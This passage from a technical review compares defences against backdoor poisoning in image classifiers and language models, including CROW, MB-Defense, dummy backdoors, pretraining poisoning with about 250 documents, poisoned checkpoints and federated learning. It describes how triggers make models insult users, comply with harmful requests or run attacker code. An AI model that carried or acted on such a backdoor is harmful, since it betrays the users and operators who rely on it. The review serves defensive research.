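- The entropy shortfall is max(0, H₀ − H), where H is the entropy of a prediction and H₀ is a minimum set by the defender. It penalises excessive confidence.

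Training therefore makes the two views more similar inside the network and less similar at the output. Fang and colleagues argue that the output penalty produces an especially large gradient on poisoned examples because their two outputs are nearly identical. The formula doesn't support this, because cosine similarity reaches its maximum when two distributions are identical, and its gradient there is zero.

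If one view of a clean photograph gives "dog" a probability of 60% and "puppy" 40%, and the other view reverses them, the similarity is still 0.92 and the gradient is not zero. Two identical predictions of "banana" have a similarity of 1 but produce no gradient. The penalty may still weaken backdoors, but probably not for the stated reason.

The table shows attack success on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. The low-frequency attack hides its trigger in gradual variations across the image, and the dual-key attack needs two triggers at once. The undefended figures are for OpenFlamingo.

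| Attack | No defence | OpenFlamingo | Otter | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.9% | 48.7% | 55.0% | 52.1% |
| Blended | 98.5% | 58.6% | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| Low-frequency | 98.9% | 38.7% | 42.8% | 40.1% |
| WaNet | 96.7% | 45.8% | 48.4% | 46.2% |
| Input-aware | 98.1% | 27.1% | 32.8% | 30.6% |
| Dual-key | 98.9% | 30.7% | 35.3% | 34.0% |

The reductions are large, but every attack still succeeds more than a quarter of the time. The defence also lowered OpenFlamingo's caption quality on clean data, from 98.9 to 89.4 on CIDEr, which scores captions by comparing them with human-written ones. Under the BadNets attack, the defence raised the score from 1.5 to 45.5, about half the normal level.

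Fang and colleagues acknowledge that triggers which cover the whole image or vary between images, such as Blended and input-aware ones, remain harder to suppress, and they see this as a possible limit of changing only a small region. Masking 5% of a Blended image leaves most of the trigger in place, and Blended has the highest remaining success rate on all three models. But the input-aware attack has the lowest. The trigger's extent also can't fully explain the results, because WaNet and the low-frequency attack affect the whole image too, yet both succeeded less often against the defence than the small BadNets patch.

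In a BadNets test that added the penalties one at a time, the feature penalty alone cut attack success from 98.1% to 65.6%. Adding the output penalty lowered it to 53.7%, and then adding the entropy penalty lowered it to 48.7%. Fang and colleagues describe the output penalty as the core of the method, although the feature penalty produced the larger fall. The order may have favoured the feature penalty, since the first penalty added has the most attack success to remove.

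On Flickr30k, another captioning dataset, the method left BadNets at 53.0%, compared with 71.3% to 88.5% for three existing defences. Those three act on a trained model or its inputs, so the comparison doesn't show how the method ranks among defences that act during training. The method roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

### Consistency from layer to layer

Another regulariser works on the model's internal representations and needs no second view of the input. Each layer of a transformer adjusts the representation of every token. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each representation and the one from the previous layer. Adding a trigger word disrupted these similarities in a backdoored copy of Llama-2-7B, especially in the early and middle layers, but hardly affected them in a clean copy.

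CROW penalises such disruptions. For each token, hₗ is the representation after layer l:

consistency loss = average over layers and tokens of [1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁)]

The defender doesn't know the trigger, so CROW creates a disturbance of its own. It calculates how the consistency loss depends on every number in the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. It then moves each number by a small amount ε, usually 0.1, in the direction that raises the loss. The model processes this disturbed input, and training minimises:

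total loss = language-modelling loss + α × consistency loss on the disturbed input

Min and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that layers which barely change their inputs can't amplify a trigger much. Even small amplifications compound, so if each of 32 layers enlarged a disturbance by 10%, it would be about 21 times larger at the end. The argument is plausible but not a proof, because the penalty measures how much a layer changes a single input, while amplification depends on how much the layer increases the distance between two nearby inputs.

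CROW repairs a model that is already poisoned. Min and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning models on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses, with 500 poisoned examples. They then applied CROW to these models, using 100 clean examples. The experiments test whether the regulariser can remove a backdoor, but not whether it can stop one from forming. If a defender used the same penalty while fine-tuning on poisoned data, the language-modelling loss would keep reinforcing the backdoor, and the penalty might be too weak to counteract it.

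The experiments covered five attacks. One used the nonsense word "BadMagic" as its trigger, two used short phrases, and two used all three triggers, either separately or together. The attacker wanted the model either to insult the user or to refuse the request. The table gives the average attack success rate over the five attacks, with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 clean examples for comparison.

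| Model and behaviour | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B, insults | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B, refusals | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |

The 84.1% figure is the mean of the five individual results. The published average of 92.09% doesn't match them.

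The backdoor in CodeLlama, a code-generating model, made it insert a line that prints "pwned". CROW reduced the backdoor's success rate from 63.4% to 0.9% in the 7-billion-parameter version and from 73.0% to 3.0% in the 13-billion-parameter version. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 3.1% and 9.9%, which suggests that much of the improvement on this task came from training on clean examples.

Min and colleagues say that CROW consistently reduces attack success to below 5%, but their results include exceptions. "BadMagic" still made Llama-2-7B refuse 19.6% of the time, and the three triggers together made Llama-2-13B refuse 25.0% of the time. Increasing α by 1 brought the refusal rate for "BadMagic" below 3%.

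A larger α also makes the model less helpful. On CodeLlama-7B, raising α from 5.5 to 11 lowered the score on MT-Bench, where another language model marks answers out of 10, from 3.95 to 3.23. Ordinary fine-tuning often scored higher than CROW. For Llama-2-7B with the insult backdoors, fine-tuning averaged 5.27 and CROW averaged 3.77, both above the undefended model's 2.51.

The disturbance matters most for the hard-to-remove refusal backdoors. On Llama-2-7B, the consistency penalty alone left the attack success rate of "BadMagic" at 49.0%, compared with 19.6% for full CROW. A version that compared only the original and disturbed embeddings, without the later layers, left it at 98.0%.

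CROW did much worse in a later test by the developers of the dummy backdoor, who used Llama-3.1-8B and backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. It reduced the success rates of three attacks only from 83.8% to 75.8%, from 92.9% to 90.9% and from 77.8% to 76.8%. The test used a tenth of Min and colleagues' learning rate, which may explain part of the difference. It also used a newer model and a different malicious behaviour. Min and colleagues did not test attackers who know about CROW, but they note that such attackers might reduce the disruption between layers.

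### Planting a known backdoor and removing it

A defender can also plant a second backdoor and then train the model to ignore that backdoor's trigger, hoping this removes the attacker's backdoor too. PDB keeps the defender's backdoor in the finished image classifier, but two 2026 methods for language models remove it before deployment.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents a method called MB-Defense. The defender replaces 4% of the instruction data with examples containing four made-up triggers, such as "mn" and "bb". Each trigger has its own response, a string of random words. The model trains on this data together with the attacker's poison and learns both kinds of backdoor.

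The defender then takes 128 clean examples, adds the planted triggers to their instructions and fine-tunes the model with:

loss = cross-entropy on the clean example − λ log σ(P(clean response) / P(planted response))

Both probabilities are for the instruction with a planted trigger, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). As written, the second part of the loss, before multiplication by λ, is about 0.69 when the planted response is far more likely than the clean one, 0.31 when they are equally likely, and less than 0.01 when the clean response is five times as likely. Training therefore teaches the model to answer the instruction despite the trigger.

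Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of Alpaca, about 10,000 examples, a far larger attack than the one CROW was tested against. They tested four triggers: a rare token, a sentence structure, an inserted sentence and a style of rewriting. Each caused either insults or refusals. On Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B, the attacks succeeded 35.8% to 96.3% of the time without a defence, and at most 3.7% of the time with MB-Defense. Fine-tuning on the same 128 examples without planting anything left attack success as high as 94.5%.

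MB-Defense made some models less capable. Qwen3-8B trained on clean data followed 90.4% of ordinary instructions correctly, as judged by GPT-4o. After poisoning and MB-Defense, it followed between 76.6% and 88.9% correctly, depending on the attack.

The number of planted triggers also matters. The table shows how often attacks that cause insults succeeded on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Planted triggers | Rare token | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | Rewriting style |
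|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

Kim and Lee suggest that with six triggers, the model learns to respond unusually to anything odd in an instruction, which also strengthens the attacker's backdoor.

The method assumes that the attacker's and defender's triggers come to share an internal representation. Kim and Lee measured how much of the change caused by the defender's planted trigger lay in the directions most affected by the attacker's trigger. The overlap was far above chance, averaging 30% for insults and 38% for refusals. But when they replaced the attacker's rare token with a harmless one, the overlap in the insult test was 47%, compared with 43% for the planted trigger. The measurement may therefore partly reflect how the model reacts to any strange token.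 The evidence for a shared representation is stronger for triggers based on sentence structure or style, where planted triggers overlapped more than harmless paraphrases.

The dummy backdoor relies on a similar idea but copies the attacker's goal. Its developers recorded how much each trigger changed the model's activations on average:

change at layer l = average of [hₗ(input with trigger) − hₗ(input)]

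In models trained with two backdoors that both made the model comply with harmful requests, the two triggers caused similar changes in activations in the middle and later layers. The cosine similarity between these changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and usually 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Different triggers may thus use the same internal route from refusing to complying. Similar outputs could also explain the similarity, but it remained high in four examples where the two triggers led to clearly different responses.

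In the training-time version, the defender adds 200 examples in which a harmful request with the trigger "BadMagic" gets a harmful answer. The main experiments mixed these with 20,000 clean examples, 200 of the attacker's examples, and some untriggered harmful requests paired with refusals. The model then trains on another 200 examples in which the same trigger leads to a refusal. The model learns the attacker's backdoor at first, so this method also removes a backdoor instead of preventing it, even though the defender controls the whole training run.

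Across three models and three types of attack, the attacker's trigger worked 51.5% to 89.9% of the time before the removal step and at most 3.0% of the time afterwards. MT-Bench scores hardly changed or rose slightly. When the defender received a finished model instead, the highest remaining success rate was 7.1%. Teaching a finished Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests without planting a trigger was much less effective, and the three attacks still succeeded 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2% of the time.

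These results depend on the defender knowing what the attacker wants the model to do, though not which trigger activates it. When the dummy backdoor produced insults and the attacker's backdoor produced harmful answers, the attack still succeeded 61.6%, 48.5% and 83.8% of the time on the three models, compared with about 80% to 83% before the removal step. Planting one dummy backdoor for each likely goal might help, but the method's developers haven't tested this and warn that it could make the model less useful.

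MB-Defense doesn't need to know the attacker's goal, which seems to conflict with this result. The choice of planted response may explain the difference. Kim and Lee found that random words worked much better than ordinary sentences, and the dummy backdoor in the failed test produced the ordinary phrase "You are stupid". The number of triggers may matter too, since MB-Defense failed completely against the sentence-structure attack when it used only one trigger.

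### Poisoned documents in pretraining

All four defences deal with backdoors planted during fine-tuning. Pretraining uses far more data, much of it from the public web, where an attacker can publish poisoned documents. Earlier research usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this data, which implied that attacking a larger model would require many more documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

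At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The backdoor also became effective at similar points in training for models of different sizes, which suggests that the number of poisoned documents a model has seen matters more than their share of the data.

The model learned only to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this backdoor partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a more complex behaviour, or that the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean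 text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's hosted service.

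*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that pretraining backdoors that cause more serious behaviour can survive clean post-training in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and are stronger in the larger models.

Defences that select a fixed percentage of the data have a problem when the number of poisoned documents does not grow with the training set. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would contain about 155 million documents. Isolating 1% of them, as ABL does with images, would set aside about 1.5 million documents to catch 250 poisoned ones. Even if these included all 250, nearly all the text the model unlearned would be clean.

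None of the four defences in this section has been tested this way. The dummy backdoor worked on a 32-billion-parameter model, so model size alone may not be an obstacle, but its developers added both backdoors during fine-tuning on about 20,000 clean examples. CROW needs only the finished model and some clean text, so it could in principle repair a model poisoned during pretraining, but Min and colleagues tested it only on backdoors from fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues tested no dedicated defence and left that to future work.

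## What each defence must see and change in the training pipeline

Most of the defences covered so far need access to the training run, but CROW and the post-training version of the dummy backdoor can repair a model after someone else has trained it. The table compares one defence from each of the seven cases. CBD represents the methods that use a second network, and Fang and colleagues' cross-view regulariser represents those for language and multimodal models.

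All seven defences need the individual training examples with their labels or, for a generative model, the intended responses. The table lists what else each defence must read and what it changes in the final network's training.

| Defence | Must also read | Must change | Auxiliary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Activations | Data | Yes |
| DP-SGD | Each example's gradient | Weight update | No |
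| ABL | Each example's loss | Loss, schedule | No |
| DBD | Each example's loss, activations | Loss, schedule, data | No |
| NONE | Activations | Weights, schedule, data | No |
| CBD | Each example's loss, activations | Loss | Yes |
| Cross-view regulariser | Activations | Loss, data | No |

For spectral signatures, the auxiliary model is the network that the defender trains on all the data and then discards. None of the seven defences changes the final network's architecture, although TR, which also uses an auxiliary model, adds a temporary branch during training.

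None of them needs trusted clean examples either, although ASD, PGRL, CROW and PDB do.

### Decisions that depend on the current weights

The user of a finished model cannot apply any of the seven defences, because training is over and the user usually does not have the training examples. A customer who uploads data to a training service has the examples, but six of the seven defences also change the loss, the weights or the schedule, and the right change depends on what the network has learned so far.

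In its first 20 epochs, ABL must decide whether to lower or raise the loss on each image. On CIFAR-10, this takes a million decisions over 10,000 updates (with batches of 100). The defender can't make these decisions in advance because they depend on each image's current loss, and a clean image that starts with a loss of 2.3 may have a loss of 0.4 several epochs later. A customer who uses a service that returns only the trained model can't see these losses or act on them.

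DP-SGD has to act even earlier in each step, clipping each image's gradient before the training program sums the gradients, because clipping the total doesn't reduce any single image's share of it.

Abad and colleagues define an in-training defender as someone who has the data, the model, its weights and the training settings, and controls the whole procedure. No defence in the table uses all of that access, but most use some part that an outside customer lacks.

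### What a hosted service lets customers control

OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the technical reference for its fine-tuning service, has the customer name a base model, upload a training file and pick one of three methods: supervised training on example responses, training on preferences between responses, or reinforcement learning. The basic settings are the batch size, a learning-rate multiplier and the number of epochs. None of these options lets the customer read an example's loss or gradient, or change how the service uses either in training.

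Two other options come closer to a defence. Preference training has a setting, beta, that controls a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a form of regularisation, but it restricts what the model learns from clean and poisoned examples alike. In reinforcement learning, the customer supplies a grader, which can be their own Python script, to score the model's responses. For example, a customer could give low scores to responses that contain insults, but would first have to suspect that the backdoor causes them. The grader also scores only responses, while the defences in the table need activations or gradients.

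Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* lists the same three basic settings and lets the customer fix the random seed. The cloud company Nebius also offers weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights during training, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Both methods can limit how much a model changes, but neither singles out suspicious examples.

A provider could run a defence on its customers' behalf. Existing safeguards don't seem to be enough. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues found that GPT models remained vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data even with moderation systems.

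OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. According to a company notice quoted in the forum post *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying base model.

### Screening the data before uploading it

Unlike the other defences in the table, spectral signatures changes only the data. A customer can train a surrogate (a separate model under the customer's control), use its activations to find suspicious examples, and upload the rest. The hosted service then trains normally, and its operator needn't know about the screening.

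Other methods that end with an ordinary training run could work the same way. HARVEY does all its sorting with reference networks before it trains the final one. Du and colleagues use DP-SGD to rank examples by loss, and this private training could be done on the surrogate.

This exception is only partial. The surrogate has to learn the backdoor clearly enough to reveal it, and Le and colleagues found that the best settings vary from attack to attack. Class-by-class screening is also hard to apply to free text.

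The hosted model may also learn the backdoor from the poisoned examples that the filter misses. Training the surrogate on the filtered file wouldn't rule this out, because the hosted model may need fewer examples than the surrogate to learn it.

The dummy backdoor might offer another way around the restriction. In the training-time version of *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the defender plants a backdoor in one run and removes it in another. Both runs minimise ordinary cross-entropy and differ only in their data, so a customer could in principle submit them as two jobs, if the service allowed further training of a model it had already fine-tuned. But the main version needs examples of harmful requests with harmful answers, which a provider might well reject, and its developers tested it on open models rather than through a hosted service.

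### Poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can compromise coding agents, even making them run an attacker's code on the user's computer. Both can produce the same malicious behaviour, but in-training defences address only poisoned datasets.

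A company that fine-tunes a clean model on a poisoned dataset controls the training run, so it can screen the examples, change the loss or clip the gradients. If the company instead downloads a poisoned checkpoint, the model has already learned the backdoor, usually from data the company has never seen. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists fine-tuned models on public hubs such as Hugging Face among the possible sources of these backdoors.

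Fine-tuning the downloaded model gives the company control of a training run, but the backdoor may have been planted in an earlier one. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived clean post-training, so screening the post-training data would have found nothing. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, their largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present.

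Some checkpoint backdoors involve no poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons in a finished model was enough to plant one. An intruder who gained access to the stored weights could therefore backdoor a model even if the organisation had run a good defence during training.

Ordinary malware scanning doesn't solve this problem either. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a scanner can look for malicious code packaged with a model, but this kind of backdoor is a behaviour encoded in the weights.

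A better check is to compare the weights with an earlier copy. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while edits to a few neurons tend to cause large changes in a few places. The comparison requires a trustworthy original and probably works less well on backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning, because those can also change the weights broadly.

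### Federated learning

In federated learning, participants called clients calculate updates on their own data and send them to a central server. The server controls part of the training process but never sees the clients' examples. According to *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, the server can see at most a combined gradient or representation from each client.

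Federated learning hides from the server much of what these defences need to inspect. Suppose a client has 500 images, ten of them poisoned, and sends the server the average representation of all 500. If the poisoned images lie 8 units from the clean ones, they move the average by only 0.16. The server can only judge the client as a whole. Honest clients can screen their own data, as in SCRUB-FL, but a malicious client could refuse.

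In federated learning, the server can adapt some defences by treating each client as a single example. It can apply SPECTRE to the clients' gradients or average representations, or clip each client's update and add noise, much as DP-SGD does with the gradients of individual examples. DBD and ABL are harder to adapt because they need to sort individual examples.

These adapted defences must also keep working over long periods, since federated models often train continuously. A defence may let through a small amount of poison in each round, and the effects accumulate, which the paper calls backdoor leakage. On EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, the attack's success rate eventually approached 100% against all the existing defences tested.

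The paper's own defence, shadow learning, trains two models. The main model learns from every client, including malicious ones, so it may acquire the backdoor. The shadow model learns only from clients that pass a filter, and the server stops training it early. When the main model assigns an input to the suspected target class, the server uses the shadow model's prediction instead. If the target class is unknown, the server can train a shadow model for each likely target.

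On EMNIST, shadow learning reduced attack success by 95% to 99%. Early stopping works only if the model learns the main task before the backdoor, which happened when a small enough share of clients was malicious. With a larger share, the model learned the backdoor first, as in Li and colleagues' experiments with ABL. The filter therefore has to remove enough malicious clients for early stopping to work.

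Shadow learning also assumes that the server can see each client's update separately. Many federated systems protect privacy by combining the updates before the server sees them, but the paper suggests that its method could be extended to such systems.

### When the trainer is the attacker

A company that trains a model for someone else can promise to use ABL or DP-SGD and then leave it out. It can also poison the data. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher deliberately trained models to repair security flaws correctly but add an extra line whenever the code comes from the Linux kernel. The trigger is the kind of project, so there is no secret word to search for. A customer who tested such a model on other software would see only correct repairs.

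When a company trains a model for a customer, the finished model gives the customer little evidence of how it was trained. A network trained with ABL has the same architecture as one trained normally, and often similar clean accuracy. The company could provide training logs, but it could also invent them. Repeating the training independently would be more convincing, but the customer would need the computing power and expertise it was paying the company to provide. With a fixed seed, Microsoft's service should give the same result when a customer repeats a job, apart from rare differences, but matching results would show only that the service trained both models the same way.

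A customer could test the company by hiding a harmless backdoor in the training data and checking whether the finished model responds to its trigger. If the model responds, the promised defence either didn't run or didn't work on that trigger. If it doesn't, the company may have used the defence, but could still have added its own backdoor to the model afterwards by training it further or editing its weights.

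Trusted hardware, which can prove to an outsider which program it ran, might make it harder to skip the defence. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* suggests using it to make clients follow the training procedure. For hosted training, the proof would also have to show that the customer received the model the program produced, with its weights unchanged.

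## What the defences cost in computation

A defender who controls the training run must also be able to afford the defence. Most of the cost depends on how often examples go through a network, so simple counting gives a rough estimate:

cost = passes per example × epochs × number of models trained

One pass means a full training step for one example, consisting of the forward pass, the gradient calculation and the update. The gradient calculation takes roughly twice as much work as the forward pass, so a forward pass alone, which is enough to record a loss or a representation, counts as about a third of a pass. The total for a defence with several stages is the sum of the passes in each stage. This count excludes memory and the search for good settings.

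### Estimates from counting passes

The table uses an undefended CIFAR-10 run of 100 epochs as its baseline and expresses every cost in ordinary epochs.

| Training | Calculation | Ordinary epochs |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 100 |
| Spectral signatures | 100 + ⅓ + 85 | about 185 |
| DP-SGD | 100 | 100, plus separate gradients |
| ABL | 20 + 60 + 20 | 100 |
| Cross-view regulariser | 2 × 100 | 200 |
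| DBD | (2 × 1,000) + (⅓ × 10) + (2 × 200) | about 2,400 |

The spectral signatures defence adds one forward pass per image and a second training run on the 85% of images that remain. ABL only divides a normal training schedule into three stages, so it adds almost no computation. Fang and colleagues describe their cross-view regulariser as roughly doubling the computation, which is consistent with its processing two versions of each image.

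DBD requires by far the most computation. Each of its 1,000 self-supervised epochs processes two views of every image. The ten classifier epochs add little because the frozen part of the network needs only a forward pass. The table's figure for the 200 semi-supervised epochs is based on an assumed two passes per image, since MixMatch must predict labels as well as train on them. The total is 24 times the baseline, or 12 times an undefended run of 200 epochs.

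### Memory for separate gradients

DP-SGD needs no extra passes through the network, but it can take much more memory than ordinary training because it needs a separate gradient for every example in the batch. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so one gradient takes up about 45 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Ordinary training needs one gradient for the whole batch, while a simple version of DP-SGD with a batch of 128 stores 128 of them, which takes nearly 6 gigabytes. For a language model with three billion weights at two bytes each, the gradients for 32 examples would fill about 190 gigabytes.

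The training program can process a few examples at a time and add up their clipped gradients as it goes. This saves memory but slows training because it uses the hardware less efficiently. Updating only a small set of added weights, as Waheed and colleagues did with Llama-3.2-3B, makes each gradient much smaller. Wang and colleagues tested how well DP-SGD stops backdoors but left it out of their timing comparison.

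### Measured times

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using a machine with six RTX 6000 GPUs. Every method in the table except DBD, which they compared with NONE separately, used 100 epochs and a batch size of 128. The times are averages of five runs.

| Training | Seconds | Relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2,898 | 1.00 |
| NONE | 3,150 | 1.09 |
| ABL | 3,197 | 1.10 |
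| Activation clustering | 4,460 | 1.54 |
| DBD | 18,988 | 6.55 |

ABL took about as long as estimated. NONE has to record activations for the whole training set, which would add about 33% if done after every epoch. The measured increase was 9%, so NONE probably does this less often. Activation clustering took less time than two full training runs, perhaps because it continued training the same network after screening, as its developers had done on MNIST.

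Gao and colleagues timed each stage of ABL, DBD and their own defence, ASD. ABL's stages are isolation, normal training and unlearning. DBD's are self-supervised learning, classifier training and semi-supervised fine-tuning. ASD's are the three phases in which the clean pool grows. All times are in seconds.

| Defence | Dataset | Total | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | CIFAR-10 | 3,200 | 740 | 2,450 | 10 |
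| ABL | Traffic signs | 2,275 | 520 | 1,750 | 5 |
| ABL | ImageNet subset | 3,855 | 900 | 2,940 | 15 |
| ASD | CIFAR-10 | 9,990 | 4,980 | 2,490 | 2,520 |
| ASD | Traffic signs | 8,210 | 4,920 | 2,460 | 830 |
| ASD | ImageNet subset | 27,030 | 13,500 | 6,750 | 6,780 |
| DBD | CIFAR-10 | 45,850 | 30,000 | 80 | 15,770 |
| DBD | Traffic signs | 38,637 | 23,000 | 57 | 15,580 |
| DBD | ImageNet subset | 223,100 | 180,000 | 350 | 42,750 |

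On the ImageNet subset, DBD took about 62 hours, including 50 for self-supervised learning. On CIFAR-10, that stage took 65% of DBD's time, less than the 83% estimated by counting passes. A self-supervised epoch took 30 seconds and a semi-supervised one 79, although the estimate assigns both the same amount of computation. Running time therefore depends on more than the number of passes, and can change with batch size, image processing and how a program defines an epoch.

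ABL's last stage, unlearning, took only ten seconds in Gao and colleagues' version. If the first stage lasted the usual 20 epochs, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 37 seconds, so five epochs of unlearning on the full dataset would have taken about three minutes. Their version therefore probably processed only the isolated images, unlike Li and colleagues' original.

ASD needs no self-supervised stage, but its semi-supervised epochs are slow, at about 83 seconds each on CIFAR-10. The temporary network copy in its last phase added only about one second per epoch, partly because ASD updates just the last three layers of the copy. One second still seems very short for a pass through 50,000 images.

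Gao and colleagues also used ASD's loss-drop test to speed up DBD. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, this shortened the rest of DBD's last stage from 190 epochs to 25, with clean accuracy above 91% and attack success below 4%. At 79 seconds per epoch, the change saves about 13,000 seconds, or 28% of DBD's total. Self-supervised learning, which the change doesn't affect, takes most of the remaining time.

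### The cost of finding good settings

Searching over settings multiplies a defence's running time by the number of settings tried. Gao and colleagues note that ABL was the fastest of their three defences but needed a search for each attack. They tried six thresholds. At 3,200 seconds per run, six full runs on CIFAR-10 would take 19,200 seconds, nearly twice as long as one run of ASD.

CBD has a similar problem, because its developers chose the length of its first stage from three, five or eight epochs. A defender who tries all three has to train three final networks as well.

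### Why times from different papers don't match

The two sets of CIFAR-10 measurements show that combining times from different papers can be misleading. ABL took almost the same time in both, 3,197 and 3,200 seconds, but DBD took 18,988 seconds in one and 45,850 in the other. Faster hardware alone can't explain this, because it should have sped up ABL too. Wang and colleagues may have used a shorter schedule for DBD or spread its work over several GPUs.

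Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) also timed DBD in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, using a single RTX 3090 GPU. On CIFAR-10, DBD took 12.1 times as long as undefended training. This matches the estimate for a 200-epoch baseline but is almost twice Wang and colleagues' ratio.

Their results for traffic signs are harder to explain. DBD took about 33 hours, 38.6 times as long as undefended training, compared with 18 hours on CIFAR-10. The traffic-sign dataset is smaller, so one would expect DBD to be faster on it than on CIFAR-10, and Gao and colleagues found that it was 16% faster.

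Ratios are usually safer to compare than times in seconds, but they depend on the baseline. If a defence has a fixed schedule, its ratio is twice as high against a 100-epoch baseline as against a 200-epoch one.

Abad and colleagues surveyed 183 defence papers and found that only about 5% reported running time. They recommend that every paper compare the defence with undefended training on identical hardware.

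### A large evaluation

Abad and colleagues also ran their own comparison of defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Excluding runs that timed out, their 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, an average of about an hour and a half each. Including preparation and repeated runs, the study used the full annual allocation of two accounts on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer.

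PDB, AIBD (a post-training defence) and compatibility clustering (which cleans the data before training) failed to finish within ten hours. Abad and colleagues attribute this to clustering and repeated optimisation steps that become much slower on large datasets. PDB did produce results on MNIST and CIFAR-100, so the limit probably mattered mainly on ImageNet-1K. Even undefended training on a dataset of that size takes a long time, so exceeding the limit doesn't show how much time the defence itself added.

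Several ImageNet-1K runs hit a time limit of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. When the data contained no backdoor, running times stayed about the same for spectral signatures and CBD, but some other defences became faster and others slower. A defender therefore can't always predict a defence's running time on clean data from tests on poisoned data.

The experiments used each defence's default settings. Trying six settings for every run, as Gao and colleagues did for ABL's threshold, would have raised the total to more than 1,000 days.

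### Training on a smaller clean subset

Zhao and Wressnegger, who also developed HARVEY, try to offset the computation that screening adds by shortening the final training run. Their method, anti-backdoor coreset selection (ABCS), looks for a coreset, a subset that trains a network about as well as the full dataset. ABCS doesn't need to find every clean image, so it can leave out doubtful ones.

ABCS selects images by the entropy, or uncertainty, of the network's predictions. If the network gives a patched truck a 99% probability of being a bird and 1% of being a truck, the entropy is 0.06. If it gives a clean frog a 60% probability of being a frog and 40% of being a cat, the entropy is 0.67. Networks usually learn poisoned images first, so the entropy of their predictions on those images drops early in training.

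A measurement from a single epoch is unreliable, especially late in training, when the network is confident about most clean images too. In tests with the Blended attack, coresets chosen from one epoch often contained many poisoned images. ABCS therefore averages the entropy over many epochs:

score(x) = average over epochs of [(H(x) − lowest H) / (highest H − lowest H)]

Here H(x) is the entropy for image x in one epoch, and the lowest and highest values come from all the training images in that epoch. The rescaling makes scores in every epoch run from 0 to 1. Suppose a patched truck scores 0.3, 0, 0 and 0 in four epochs, while a difficult clean bird scores 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The bird's score in the last epoch is only slightly higher than the truck's, but its average is 0.60 and the truck's is 0.08.

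The method has three stages:

1. It trains a network for ten epochs to decide how large the coreset should be. The cut-off is the average rescaled entropy of the images that the network classifies correctly.
2. It continues for 40 selection epochs. In each, it trains on all the data, makes the network less certain about the images with above-average entropy, and updates every image's score.
3. It trains a new network for 200 epochs on the images with the highest scores.

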